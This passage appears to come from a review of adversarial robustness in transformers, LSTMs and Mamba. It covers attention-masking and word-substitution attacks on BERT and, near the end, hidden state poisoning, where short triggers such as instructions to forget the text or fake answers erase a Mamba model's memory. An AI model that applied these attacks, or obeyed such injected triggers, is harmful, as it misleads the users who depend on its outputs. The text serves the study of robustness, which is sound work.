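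Yudin and colleagues tested whether lower sensitivity improves robustness by training image transformers with a penalty that pushes attention away from intermediate distributions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one version of the penalty raised accuracy under a four-step gradient attack from 13.1% to 18.9%, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.1% to 88.8%. Accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, even though it could change each pixel only half as much.

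Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, relate the stability of softmax to the score spread, the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a row. A wider spread gives a weaker stability guarantee. Applying softmax only to the k highest scores can narrow the spread considerably. They studied this method for faster learning and better generalisation. It would not obviously stop an attacker, since an adversarial token with a high score would remain among the k.

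Kim and colleagues changed the attention score itself, replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key and using the same matrix for both. This gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant even for unbounded inputs, but their bound still grows slightly faster than √n. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) reduces each attention layer's sensitivity by limiting the size of its update, and the limit depends on the range of the layer's inputs. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, the known bounds for standard attention still grow with sequence length and input size. Another review, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), reports that no transformer is known to have formal guarantees against changes as large as those that convolutional image networks can certifiably withstand.

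These results do not show whether attention is more or less robust than recurrence, because that depends on the trained weights. They rule out one universal guarantee for standard attention and show that its worst case gets worse as the input gets longer. A recurrent layer can have a far worse worst case, since any amplification compounds from step to step, but it can also damp a disturbance almost completely. The bounds are also upper limits, so a large bound does not show whether the model is fragile or the bound is loose.

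### Attacking the attention weights directly

Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, left the input text unchanged and altered attention directly. Their method, HackAttend, blocks chosen query-key pairs, so that one token can no longer attend to another in a particular head. This amounts to setting Δ to minus infinity in the weight formula. The blocked weight becomes zero, and softmax redistributes its former value among the remaining tokens.

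Liong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, separately for four tasks. For each input, HackAttend ranks the layers by how much the model's confidence in its answer falls when all of a layer's heads are masked, then ranks the heads within a layer the same way. In the selected head, it blocks the 1% of token pairs with the largest gradients, where a small change would affect the model's error most. If the model's answer doesn't change, HackAttend moves on to another head. For comparison, the researchers also chose layers, heads and pairs at random.

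| Task | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate, HackAttend | Attack success rate, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM (questions about dialogues) | 64.7% | 98.9% | 61.7% |
| HellaSWAG (common-sense reasoning) | 39.6% | 99.9% | 88.4% |
| ReClor (logical reasoning) | 51.8% | 100.0% | 77.9% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 93.9% | 27.4% | 0.6% |

The random column makes the near-total success on three tasks less alarming, because blocking pairs at random also often flipped BERT's correct answers. BERT was often wrong on those tasks to begin with, and many of its correct answers probably had only a slim lead over the alternatives. Both methods could also try many masks on each input and needed only one to work. On DREAM, the random search used 76 queries to the model on average, against 19 for HackAttend.

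The 1% figure may also understate the interference. Inputs had at most 128 tokens, so 1% of one head's pairs is at most about 164, yet Liong and colleagues report an average of 2,151 blocked pairs per altered head on ReClor. But even with the limit at 0.01%, the success rate was 72.7% on DREAM, where an average of 5.7 pairs were blocked, and 84.9% on ReClor, where the average was 19.4.

Sentiment classification held up much better. Liong and colleagues suggest that it depends largely on local keywords, whereas the other tasks require the model to connect distant parts of the text. But a small mask could still sometimes reverse the prediction. In "A wildly inconsistent emotional experience", blocking the link from "a" to "emotional" in one head of the second layer changed the prediction from negative to positive. The difference between tasks matters for comparisons with LSTMs, because a sentiment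 test may be a poor measure of robustness when the answer depends on a few long-range links.

HackAttend needs access to the model's internals, and someone who can only edit the text cannot switch off individual attention links. Replacing a token changes all the scores in its own row of the attention matrix and one score in every other row, in every head at once, and these changes depend on one another. High success rates for HackAttend therefore don't imply equally high rates for word replacements. The study also didn't include a recurrent model for comparison or test any decoder-only models.

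Liong and colleagues then trained BERT with randomly masked attention to make it rely less on any single link. On DREAM, this lowered HackAttend's success rate from 91.2% to 85.1% when the attack could block 0.1% of pairs, but only from 98.9% to 97.5% when it could block 1%.

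## Word-replacement attacks on recurrent and self-attentive models

Word-replacement attacks, unlike HackAttend, work on recurrent models as well as transformers. Hsieh and colleagues used such attacks to compare the two kinds of model on three tasks.

### The one-word experiments

In one of the two classification tasks, the model classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. In the other, which used sentence pairs from MultiNLI, it classified the hypothesis as following from the premise, contradicting it, or neither. The recurrent model was a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer, and the transformer was a fine-tuned BERT. For the reviews, Hsieh and colleagues also trained a three-layer BERT from scratch to isolate the effect of pre-training. They left it out of the entailment test because it never became accurate enough.

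Every attack on the classifiers replaced one word, but the attacks differed in how they chose it. The random attack picked both the word and its replacement at random. The synonym attack tried listed synonyms for each word in turn. The attention attacks targeted the word with the highest or the lowest attention weight and tried random replacements until the answer changed. The greedy attack first blanked out each word in turn to find where the model's output changed most, then tried replacements at that position.

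Hsieh and colleagues attacked 100 test items per task, all of which every model had answered correctly. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | Sentiment: LSTM | Sentiment: BERT | Sentiment: BERT without pre-training | Entailment: LSTM | Entailment: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1% | 17.8% | 9.2% |
| Synonym list | 27% | 6% | 15% | 63% | 56% |
| Least-attended word | 16% | 11% | 32% | 57% | 53% |
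| Most-attended word | 62% | 17% | 35% | 78% | 54% |
| Greedy | 79% | 52% | 53% | 95% | 75% |

The pre-trained BERT did better than the LSTM in every row, although with 100 items a gap as small as 57% against 53% could easily be chance. The 53% for the BERT without pre-training is the most informative figure, because the greedy attack fooled this model much less often than the LSTM even though it was less accurate on ordinary reviews (87.3% against 90.7%). The difference of 26 points is about twice the margin of error, and pre-training can't explain it. The pre-trained BERT did better than the one without pre-training against the synonym and attention attacks. Pre-training may have helped there, but the pre-trained model also had more layers.

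Replacing the least-attended word fooled the small BERT 32% of the time and the LSTM only 16%. This contradicts the paper's claim that self-attentive models resisted attacks better than the LSTM, with or without pre-training. The reversal doesn't appear in the paper's summary row for attention attacks because that row includes only the most successful attack on each model.

The reversal probably has more to do with the attack than with robustness. The LSTM's attention layer is just below its classifier, so its weights indicate fairly directly which words affect the prediction. For the two BERT models, the attack used attention weights averaged over the heads of the first layer, which is far from the output. In the small BERT, replacing the least-attended word worked almost as well as replacing the most-attended one, so those weights were a poor guide to importance. The gap between 62% and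 17% for the most-attended word probably exaggerates the LSTM's weakness, because the attacker had better information about which of its words to replace. The greedy attack is a fairer test because it uses each model's own output to find the weak position.

Both kinds of model used attention, so the experiment compares self-attention with recurrence plus attention. Attacks on the sentence "I truly enjoyed my visit here" show how differently the models can fail. The attack on the LSTM replaced "my" with "cello". "Cello" received a weight of only 0.06, but the weight of "enjoyed" fell from 0.53 to 0.31, that of "visit" rose from 0.09 to 0.27, and the prediction became negative. The attack on BERT replaced "enjoyed" with "jammed". BERT's attention weights barely changed, which Hsieh and colleagues present as a sign of stability, but the prediction still flipped, presumably because of the new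 word's value vector.

The attack's average relative change to each model's internal vectors was 0.83 for the LSTM and 0.56 for BERT. This fits the claim that a changed word disturbs BERT less, but the figures are hard to compare because the two models represent text in different spaces.

### The translation test

The third task was translation between English and German, tested on 200 sentence pairs. In one attack, Hsieh and colleagues changed up to three input words to make a chosen keyword appear in the translation. This succeeded for 27.5% of sentences with an LSTM and 10.5% with a transformer. In another test, they replaced one random word per sentence with a common typo. The LSTM's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell 46%, from 25.10 to 13.44, while the transformer's fell 25%, from 34.90 to 26.02.

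These results are weak evidence about architecture. Hsieh and colleagues trained the LSTM on 453,000 sentence pairs but used a public, pretrained transformer. The transformer was also a much better translator to begin with, and a better translator may be better at guessing what a misspelled sentence means.

### Whether the altered sentences kept their meaning

An attack succeeds only if the right answer stays the same. If "good restaurant" becomes "bad restaurant", a model that switches to "negative" is right. Hsieh and colleagues therefore designed a second version of the greedy attack that picks the replacement that least changes the model's vector for the whole sentence. It fooled the LSTM on 78% of the reviews and BERT on 50%, almost as often as the unrestricted version.

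They then asked people to judge the sentiment of the altered reviews. Only 52.1% of the judgements matched the original label for reviews that had fooled the LSTM, compared with 68.8% for those that had fooled BERT. With two possible labels, guessing would give about 50%. So many of the successful attacks on the LSTM had changed the sentiment or made it unreadable.

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* proposes correcting for this with a "real" attack success rate, which counts an example only if human annotators find that it kept its meaning (*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) concedes that this is costly to estimate). A rough version multiplies the success rate by the share of judgements that matched the original label:

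LSTM: 78% × 0.521 ≈ 41%

BERT: 50% × 0.688 ≈ 34%

The gap shrinks from 28 points to about 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 100 reviews. This calculation is crude, partly because the paper does not report how often the raters agreed with the labels of unaltered reviews. But it suggests that much of BERT's apparent advantage came from attacks on the LSTM that changed a review's actual sentiment. We cannot make the same correction for the small BERT, the comparison that best isolates architecture, because nobody rated the examples that fooled it.

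No one rated the entailment examples either, for lack of budget, and some of them look doubtful. In one, the premise was "No, I don't know" and the hypothesis was "Yes, I know", a contradiction. The attack changed the hypothesis to "Yes, I renovated", and BERT classified the new pair as neutral, which is arguably correct but counts as an error.

Later attacks also change the meaning of sentences, to varying degrees. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which replaces words with close synonyms. People gave the altered text the same label as the original for 92% of short film reviews and 85% of entailment pairs. But a sentence can keep its label even if its meaning changes. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), people rated whether the changes preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28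 and those of an earlier genetic attack averaged 2.70, both below the paper's proposed minimum of 4.

A more recent attack received the worst ratings. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025), human judges found the original meaning preserved in only 7% of the examples, changed in 63%, and reduced to nonsense in 30%. Nearly all of these examples targeted one RoBERTa model (a transformer closely related to BERT) that had already been trained on adversarial text. *Breaking BERT* (2025) cites a study in which 96% to 99% of the word-substitution attacks examined failed to preserve meaning.

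Valid attacks are still possible. *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020) searched for damaging grammatical mistakes instead of replacement words. Two of the paper's authors judged 200 altered examples and gave the same answers as before on about 88%. Annotators ordinarily agree on only around 92% of entailment examples, which made up half the set.

### How much the gap depends on the attack

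TextFooler can change many words in one text. It deletes each word in turn to see how much the model's confidence falls, then starts with the word that matters most. For that word it collects up to 50 synonyms, discards those with a different part of speech, and checks that the whole sentence remains similar to the original. If a synonym changes the model's answer, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that most lowers the model's confidence and moves on to the next word.

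Jin and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 test examples per dataset. The success rates below are calculated from the accuracies they reported before and after the attack. For entailment, the recurrent model is ESIM, which uses LSTMs to compare two sentences.

| Dataset | Recurrent model: accuracy before → after | BERT: accuracy before → after | Success rate, recurrent | Success rate, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
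| MR (short film reviews) | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% | 96% | 87% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% | 99.7% | 85% |
| Yelp | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% | 98% | 93% |
| AG's News (topics) | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% | 96% | 87% |
| Fake news | 94.0% → 16.4% | 97.8% → 19.3% | 83% | 80% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 86.5% → 5.1% | 89.4% → 4.0% | 94% | 96% |
| MultiNLI (entailment) | 77.6% → 7.7% | 85.1% → 9.6% | 90% | 89% |

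BERT kept an advantage on all five classification datasets, but of at most 15 points, and had practically none on entailment. When an attack nearly always succeeds, its success rate no longer separates the models well, so the effort it requires is also worth comparing. On IMDB, TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words to fool BERT and 5.1% to fool the LSTM, and it queried BERT about 1.7 times as often. On SNLI, it needed almost the same number of changes for both models.

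*BERT-ATTACK* (2020) uses a BERT model to suggest replacement words. On IMDB it cut accuracy from 89.8% to 10.2% for an LSTM and from 98.2% to 12.4% for BERT-Large, which are success rates of 89% and 87%. On MultiNLI the success rates were also close, but the attack had to change 21.7% of the words to fool ESIM, a recurrent model, and only 7.4% to fool BERT-Large, so ESIM was harder to attack by that measure.

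Fazla and colleagues found that the gap in robustness between a bidirectional LSTM and BERT narrowed under a stronger attack. Across five misinformation-detection tasks, BERT-ATTACK fooled the LSTM in 85% of cases on average and BERT in 72%. Their own method, BeamAttack, which explores several partly altered versions of a text at once and can also delete words, raised these averages to 99% and 95%. BERT remained noticeably more robust only on rumour detection, where BeamAttack fooled it in 80% of cases, compared with 100% for the LSTM. The poor human ratings mean that many of these successes may not be genuine, and a search that changes the text too much also hides differences in robustness between models.

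The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of model. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), one BERT classifier lost 25.4% of its correct answers to an attack called A2T and 66.7% to TextFooler, on the same data. That 41-point difference is larger than the gap between the LSTM and BERT under Hsieh and colleagues' greedy attack. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), an undefended BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 91.5% to 28.1% under TextBugger and to 6.6% under TextFooler.

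The effect of an attack also depends on which model it was designed for. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT IMDB reviews that had fooled the LSTM, it classified 87.9% of them correctly. The LSTM classified 85.1% correctly on reviews that had fooled BERT. Most of the errors were therefore specific to the model under attack, so testing a new model on old adversarial examples will overstate its robustness. *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020) applied replacement rules from an attack on a convolutional network to Amazon reviews. Changing one word lowered an LSTM's accuracy by 3 points and that of DistilBERT, a smaller BERT, by only 1. But the paper reports that after four changes the rules flipped DistilBERT's answers about as often as a direct attack with full access to the convolutional network did.

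### Distractors and spelling errors

In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) made the same changes to every MultiNLI example instead of searching for a model's weaknesses. They added "and true is true" once to the hypothesis or five times to the premise, added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, or misspelled one word. None of these changes alters the correct answer. Aspillaga et al. compared three large transformers with a plain bidirectional LSTM and a stacked version that had won an earlier competition.

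| Change | BERT | Plain LSTM | Stacked LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 70.2% | 74.2% |
| "and true is true", hypothesis | 61.2% | 57.0% | 47.2% |
| "and false is not true", hypothesis | 57.3% | 51.4% | 39.5% |
| "and true is true" five times, premise | 83.7% | 49.7% | 48.2% |
| One misspelled word | 79.5% | 65.0% | 51.1% |

Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that the transformers are more robust, and BERT has the highest absolute accuracy in every row. However, when the distractor was in the hypothesis, the plain LSTM lost a smaller share of its accuracy than BERT did (19% against 29% for "and true is true"). This is partly a floor effect, because always choosing the most common answer already gives about 35% accuracy. If we count only accuracy above that level, the LSTM lost 38% and BERT lost 49%. With the negated phrase, the two lost about the same share, 54% and 57%.

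The long distractor in the premise gave the opposite result. BERT lost 2.3 points and the plain LSTM lost 20.5. The repeated irrelevant text may have filled up the LSTM's state or its summary of the sentence, while BERT could filter it out. But a single copy of the same phrase in the hypothesis did lower BERT's accuracy, so attention did not simply filter out irrelevant words. Adding more copies to the hypothesis brought the accuracy of XLNet, another transformer, almost back to its original level, perhaps because a phrase repeated five times is easier to recognise as irrelevant.

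The two LSTMs also differed greatly. One misspelled word lowered the plain LSTM's score by 5 points and the stacked one's by 23. The result of comparing BERT with "an LSTM" can therefore depend heavily on which LSTM the researchers choose. The stacked model also answered 45.2% of questions correctly without seeing the premise, compared with 35.4% for always giving the most common answer. It had apparently learned to rely on words in the hypothesis that hint at the answer, which would make it sensitive to any change there.

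On SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, BERT had a clearer advantage. Aspillaga and colleagues added a sentence that resembled an answer but was about something else. For a question about a quarterback in one Super Bowl, for example, the added sentence named another man in an invented "Champ Bowl". BERT's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 64.6%, and an LSTM-based reader's fell from 60.8% to 30.0%. Swapping two adjacent letters in every word reduced BERT's accuracy to 33.8% and the LSTM-based reader's to 17.8%. When they shuffled the letters in every word, both models lost 93% of their accuracy.

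### Separating architecture from pre-training and size

BERT and the LSTMs in these studies differ in much more than attention. Jin and colleagues' BERT had 110 million parameters, while their LSTM had one bidirectional layer with 150 hidden units, or roughly 0.4 million parameters excluding the word vectors. The LSTM started from word vectors pre-trained on 6 billion tokens, but such vectors represent each word the same way in every context. BERT learned during pre-training how words are used in context, presumably including many of the synonyms and misspellings that an attacker might use.

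Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that parameter count and pre-training could explain the transformers' advantage, though elsewhere they credit self-attention for the resistance to typos. Pre-training does affect ordinary accuracy. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) found that BERT's lead over a network trained from scratch was largest on the dataset with the least training data. Aspillaga and colleagues, like Jin and colleagues, observed that more accurate models tended to be harder to disrupt, so some of the robustness may come with the accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), a study of fraudulent text messages, reports an exception. The multilingual transformer XLM-RoBERTa was more accurate than multilingual BERT on clean messages but degraded more when the attacker disguised many characters.

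Details of training can also change the result more than the choice of architecture does. In *How Vulnerable are Pre-trained Language Models?*, Chen, Ji and Evans tested two versions each of an LSTM and BERT with a genetic attack, which repeatedly varies and selects word substitutions. For the first versions, they used the same data to validate the models and to attack them, and the attack succeeded 93.5% of the time against the LSTM and 45.5% against BERT. For the second versions, they used separate data, and the rates were 36.75% and 27.0%, which narrowed the gap from 48 points to about 10. Chen and colleagues suggest that the second versions were less confident in their answers. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the wrong answer with at least 70% confidence, so a less confident model would look more robust without being any better at ignoring substituted words.

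Training specifically for robustness has an even larger effect. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, report that a synonym attack left an ordinary bidirectional LSTM with 0.2% accuracy on IMDB. The same architecture kept 76.8% accuracy when trained with a penalty on sensitivity to the input. They also report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler for a recurrent model trained with the same penalty on BERT's token vectors, compared with 10.3% for an undefended BERT. Recurrent models can evidently be robust, although in the last case a transformer supplied the input.

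Two comparisons come closer to isolating the architecture. In one, the greedy attack fooled the three-layer BERT without pre-training much less often than the LSTM. Pre-training therefore can't be the whole explanation, but Hsieh and colleagues don't give the size of the LSTM classifier, and the doubts about meaning apply here too.

The other comes from sound recognition. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Audio-Visual Event Recognition Through the Lens of Adversary*, trained several networks on AudioSet, a collection of about two million short video clips. One network had convolutional layers followed by a recurrent layer. Another used transformer blocks instead of the recurrent layer. A third, a ResNet, was purely convolutional. The attack added noise of a fixed maximum size to the audio features. The table shows two accuracy measures, mean average precision and area under the ROC curve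 (0.5 for random guessing), before and after the attack. The figures for the self-attentive network come from a separate experiment in the same paper with the same noise limit.

| Network | Mean average precision | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.352 → 0.214 | 0.966 → 0.873 |
| Recurrent | 0.356 → 0.183 | 0.966 → 0.810 |
| Self-attentive | 0.392 → 0.104 | 0.967 → 0.865 |

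The convolutional network, a ResNet, lost the least on both measures. The self-attentive network lost the most mean average precision, 73% against 49% for the recurrent network, but it lost less area under the curve than the recurrent network did. So even with the same training data, the ranking of attention and recurrence depends on the measure. Li and colleagues suspect that the ResNet's residual links, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, hide the gradients that the attack needs. If so, the attack on the ResNet was weaker. That explanation is incomplete, since their transformer blocks also have residual links. The attack also spread noise over a whole recording, which is a different problem from replacing one word.

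A decisive test would involve training an LSTM and a transformer of equal size on the same text, attacking both with the same limit on changes, and having people check the altered sentences. The recent studies don't do this. Fazla and colleagues compare an LSTM with a much more heavily pre-trained BERT, Bouri and Saoud report their undefended LSTM and BERT under different attacks, and the 2026 smishing study compares transformers with classical classifiers. On the existing evidence, a self-attentive model probably has some advantage when an attacker replaces a single word in a sentiment task, but the size of that advantage is uncertain, and an attacker who may change several words can remove most of it.

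## How tokens can overwrite the memory of state space models

Like the older LSTM, Mamba is a recurrent model with gates that let it skip irrelevant tokens, but a token that sets those gates badly can erase what the model has stored.

### How each token sets the step size

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, started from a state space model that treats every token alike and made its update depend on the input. A Mamba layer keeps several numbers in its state for each entry of the token's vector. For one such number h and one entry x, the update at token t is

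step size: Δₜ = log(1 + exp(zₜ))

retention factor: aₜ = exp(−λΔₜ)

write factor: bₜ = Bₜ(1 − aₜ)/λ

state: hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

Here zₜ and Bₜ are learned linear functions of the layer's current input, and λ is a positive number that stays fixed after training. If the step size is close to zero, aₜ is close to 1 and bₜ is close to 0, so the state keeps its content and the token has little effect on it. If the step size is large, aₜ is close to 0 and the new token replaces the old content.

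In the simplest case, λ and Bₜ are both 1. The retention factor is then 1/(1 + exp(zₜ)), and the update becomes

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

where gₜ is the logistic function of zₜ. Suppose "great film Tuesday" enters as +1, 0 and −1 again, and the model has learned gates of 0.9 for "great" and 0.02 for the other two words. The state goes from 0.90 to 0.88 to 0.84, so "Tuesday" barely changes it. If an unfamiliar misspelling of "Tuesday" produces a gate of 0.9 instead, the state becomes 0.1 × 0.88 − 0.9 = −0.81.

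An LSTM computes its forget and input gates separately, so it can write a new token strongly and still keep the old content. In this simple form of Mamba, a gate of 0.9 writes 90% of the new token and erases 90% of the old state. In the full model, Bₜ can also weaken or strengthen the write, and each number in the state has its own λ. Gu and Dao initialize these to 1, 2, 3 and so on. With a step size of 0.1, a number with λ = 1 retains 90% of its old value and one with λ = 10 retains 37%. With a step size of 2, the number with λ = 1 retains 14% and the one with λ = 10 almost nothing.

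The step size depends on the layer's current input but not on the layer's state. A token therefore erases the same share of the state whether or not the stored content is important, although in higher layers the input already reflects earlier text.

### Skipping noise in the selective copying task

Gu and Dao tested the gates on selective copying, in which a model must remember some tokens and ignore the blanks between them. In an example from *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024), the input is "a", two blanks, "b", a blank, "c" and another blank, and the correct output is "a b c". The gaps vary at random, so a model can't succeed by counting positions. The table shows accuracy with a fixed update (an earlier model called S4) and with Mamba's input-dependent update, inside three network designs.

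| Network design | Fixed update | Input-dependent update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 18.3% | 97.0% |
| H3 | 57.0% | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 99.8% |

The input-dependent update accounts for most of the improvement, as the earlier example with a single fixed retention factor would suggest.

In a second task, the model had to recall which token had followed a given token earlier in the sequence. Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens. Mamba answered perfectly even at 1,048,576 tokens. No other model worked beyond twice the training length, including the attention models, which they could test only up to 16,384 tokens. Problems with encoding unfamiliar positions may explain part of the attention models' failure, but a recurrent model can ignore a very large number of irrelevant tokens when it has learned to recognise them.

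*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a one-layer Mamba that classifies an input from labelled examples in its prompt. Some examples contain an extra pattern and have random labels. The gate learns to suppress these corrupted examples, and the model can stay accurate even as their share approaches 100%. A one-layer transformer with linear attention, which has no softmax or gate, generalises well only when the share is below half.

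However, the guarantee for Mamba requires new corruptions to resemble combinations of those seen in training. If test prompts are as long as training prompts, it also requires a smaller share of examples to be corrupted than in training. The theorem doesn't compare Mamba with ordinary softmax attention, which can give a corrupted example a low weight.

Ordinary text is harder because the model can't always predict which tokens will matter later. According to *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), Mamba retrieves information much less accurately than transformers even when the question comes before the text. Limited memory doesn't obviously explain this, because the gates could in principle discard everything unrelated to the question. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) tried to reconstruct the input from Mamba's hidden states and found the greatest losses for mathematical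 tokens, organisation names and non-standard dialects of English, some of which a user might ask about.

### Erasing memory with a short sequence

Gu and Dao present the ability to reset the state as an advantage. For example, the model can clear its memory between unrelated documents that share one input. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) argue that an attacker can cause such a reset in the middle of a document. They call this attack hidden state poisoning, and they call the short sequence that causes the reset a trigger.

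Their argument starts with a set of tokens that all have a retention factor of at most ρ, where ρ is below 1. Each such token multiplies the old state by at most ρ, so after L of them

size of the remaining old content ≤ ρᴸ × ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the size of the state before the trigger. Let m be the largest contribution that any token in the set can write. If the last token of the trigger writes that much, its contribution exceeds what remains of the old content once

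L > log(‖h‖/m) / (−log ρ)

If the old state is ten times as large as m, this takes 4 tokens at ρ = 0.5, 22 at ρ = 0.9, and 230 at ρ = 0.99. A transformer has no equivalent process, because earlier tokens' keys and values remain available however many tokens follow.

The inequality in the proof describes ordinary forgetting in Mamba as well as poisoning, because every token in the standard design has a retention factor below 1. A poisoning attack needs tokens with unusually low factors, and the proof does not show that a trained model's vocabulary contains any. The proof also compares only the sizes of the old content and the new input. Old content that is smaller may still be readable if it lies in different parts of the state. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found that Mamba recalls the beginning and end of a list best and attributes this partly to a few long-term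 memory channels. A trigger that wipes most of the state could leave such channels largely intact.

Using an automated search, Le Mercier and colleagues found six-token triggers that almost determined the direction of the first layer's state. With the best trigger, the state after an informative text plus the trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.997 to the state after the trigger alone (1 means identical direction). They also used a more powerful search to optimise triggers for overwriting this layer, but most of these harmed the model's answers less than plain English sentences did. They conclude that overwriting the first layer is not enough.

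### The retrieval test

A new benchmark measured the harm using 120 abstracts of machine learning papers published in 2025, each with two True/False questions. The model read a target abstract, then a trigger, then six unrelated abstracts, and had to answer the questions about the target. The seven plain-language triggers were instructions to ignore or forget the text, or imitations of an answer the model had supposedly already given. In some versions, a reminder to focus on the target abstract came before the questions.

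The skill score is (accuracy − 0.5)/0.5, with negative results set to zero, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The main comparison is between Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. The transformer SmolLM3-3B and the hybrids Jamba-1.7-Mini and Nemotron-3-Nano are fine-tuned to follow instructions. Mamba-2 is Mamba's successor.

| Model | Reminder | No trigger | Average over seven triggers | Range over triggers |
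|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | no | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017–0.200 |
| Mamba-2.8b | yes | 0.275 | 0.165 | 0.083–0.275 |
| Pythia-2.8b | no | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004–0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | no | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983–1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | no | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992–1.000 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | yes | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.058–0.267 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | yes | 0.892 | 0.926 | 0.683–1.000 |

Without the reminder, the triggers cut Mamba's skill score by 62% on average, which corresponds to a fall in accuracy from about 62% to 55%. The effect is probably real, because across all versions of the prompt, five of the seven triggers lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 5.0 to 8.1 points. The other two lowered it by less than 2 points.

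The reminder nearly doubled Mamba's average score under attack, from 0.091 to 0.165. Since the reminder comes after the trigger and the model can't reread the abstract, some of the abstract's information must have survived in memory. Part of the damage therefore occurs because the model fails to use what remains in memory, which the ρᴸ argument doesn't cover.

The comparison with transformers is much less clear. Pythia scored close to chance even without the triggers, so its score had little room to fall. Le Mercier and colleagues report that the triggers improved its score by 41%, although the figures in their table work out to 59%. Either way, the change is negligible, from 0.033 to about 0.05. Even under attack, Mamba scored higher on average than Pythia.

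Le Mercier and colleagues added SmolLM3 to rule out a floor effect. It stayed at or above 0.983 under every trigger, but it answered every question correctly without one and may have favoured its answers by a wide margin. Mamba often favoured the correct answer only narrowly, so a much smaller disturbance could change its answers. Le Mercier and colleagues argue that the difference must come from the architecture because transformers less and more skilled than Mamba were both unaffected. That doesn't follow, because neither transformer matched Mamba's intermediate level of skill. They acknowledge that they knew of no openly available instruction-tuned Mamba of comparable size, and rest the architectural claim on the proposed mechanism instead.

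The wording of the triggers gives that mechanism some support. In a larger search with Mamba, a fake answer stating that the model had deleted the earlier content lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. A nearly identical one stating that the model had kept the content still lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, so an instruction to forget cannot fully explain the drop. But the form of a fake answer may also lead any language model to process the text that follows as a new task, and the 7.5-point trigger was the most harmful of 108, so chance probably inflates its effect somewhat.

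### A second stage in the middle layers

Overwriting the first layer didn't explain the damage, so Le Mercier and colleagues compared the size of each layer's output just after the trigger with the skill score. In layer 29 of 64, the correlation was −0.97, meaning that larger outputs went with worse scores. They propose a second stage of poisoning in which the middle layers amplify the disturbance.

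That figure seems to include an error corrected elsewhere in the paper. The original code removed the prompt from the model's output by counting characters. With one trigger, the count was off by one, so "True" became "rue" and every answer was marked wrong. After the correction, Mamba's accuracy was 59.7% with this trigger and 61.5% without one, a small drop even though the trigger had produced the largest output in layer 29.

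The correlation between the corrected scores with the reminder and the published layer sizes is only about −0.1. It becomes −0.97 if the affected trigger's score is set to zero, as the faulty code would have done, and −0.94 over the remaining seven conditions if that trigger is left out. Layer 29 may therefore still be connected with the damage, but a large output there doesn't reliably mean that the model has lost information.

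### Hybrids and Mamba-2

A hybrid of state space and attention layers could avoid this overwriting because attention can still read the original tokens after a state space layer has lost them. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that one Mamba layer followed by one attention layer can solve selective copying. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes attention layers retrieving earlier tokens while recurrent layers track how a situation changes. Both results make it plausible that a few attention layers would protect retrieval, although neither concerns attacks.

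Jamba fits this expectation. Seven-eighths of its layers are Mamba layers, yet none of the plain-language triggers lowered its score below 0.992. Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, scored 0.892 without a trigger, at least 0.900 with six of the triggers, and 0.683 with the seventh. Both models are much larger than Mamba-2.8b and follow instructions far better, so attention may not be the only reason for their higher scores.

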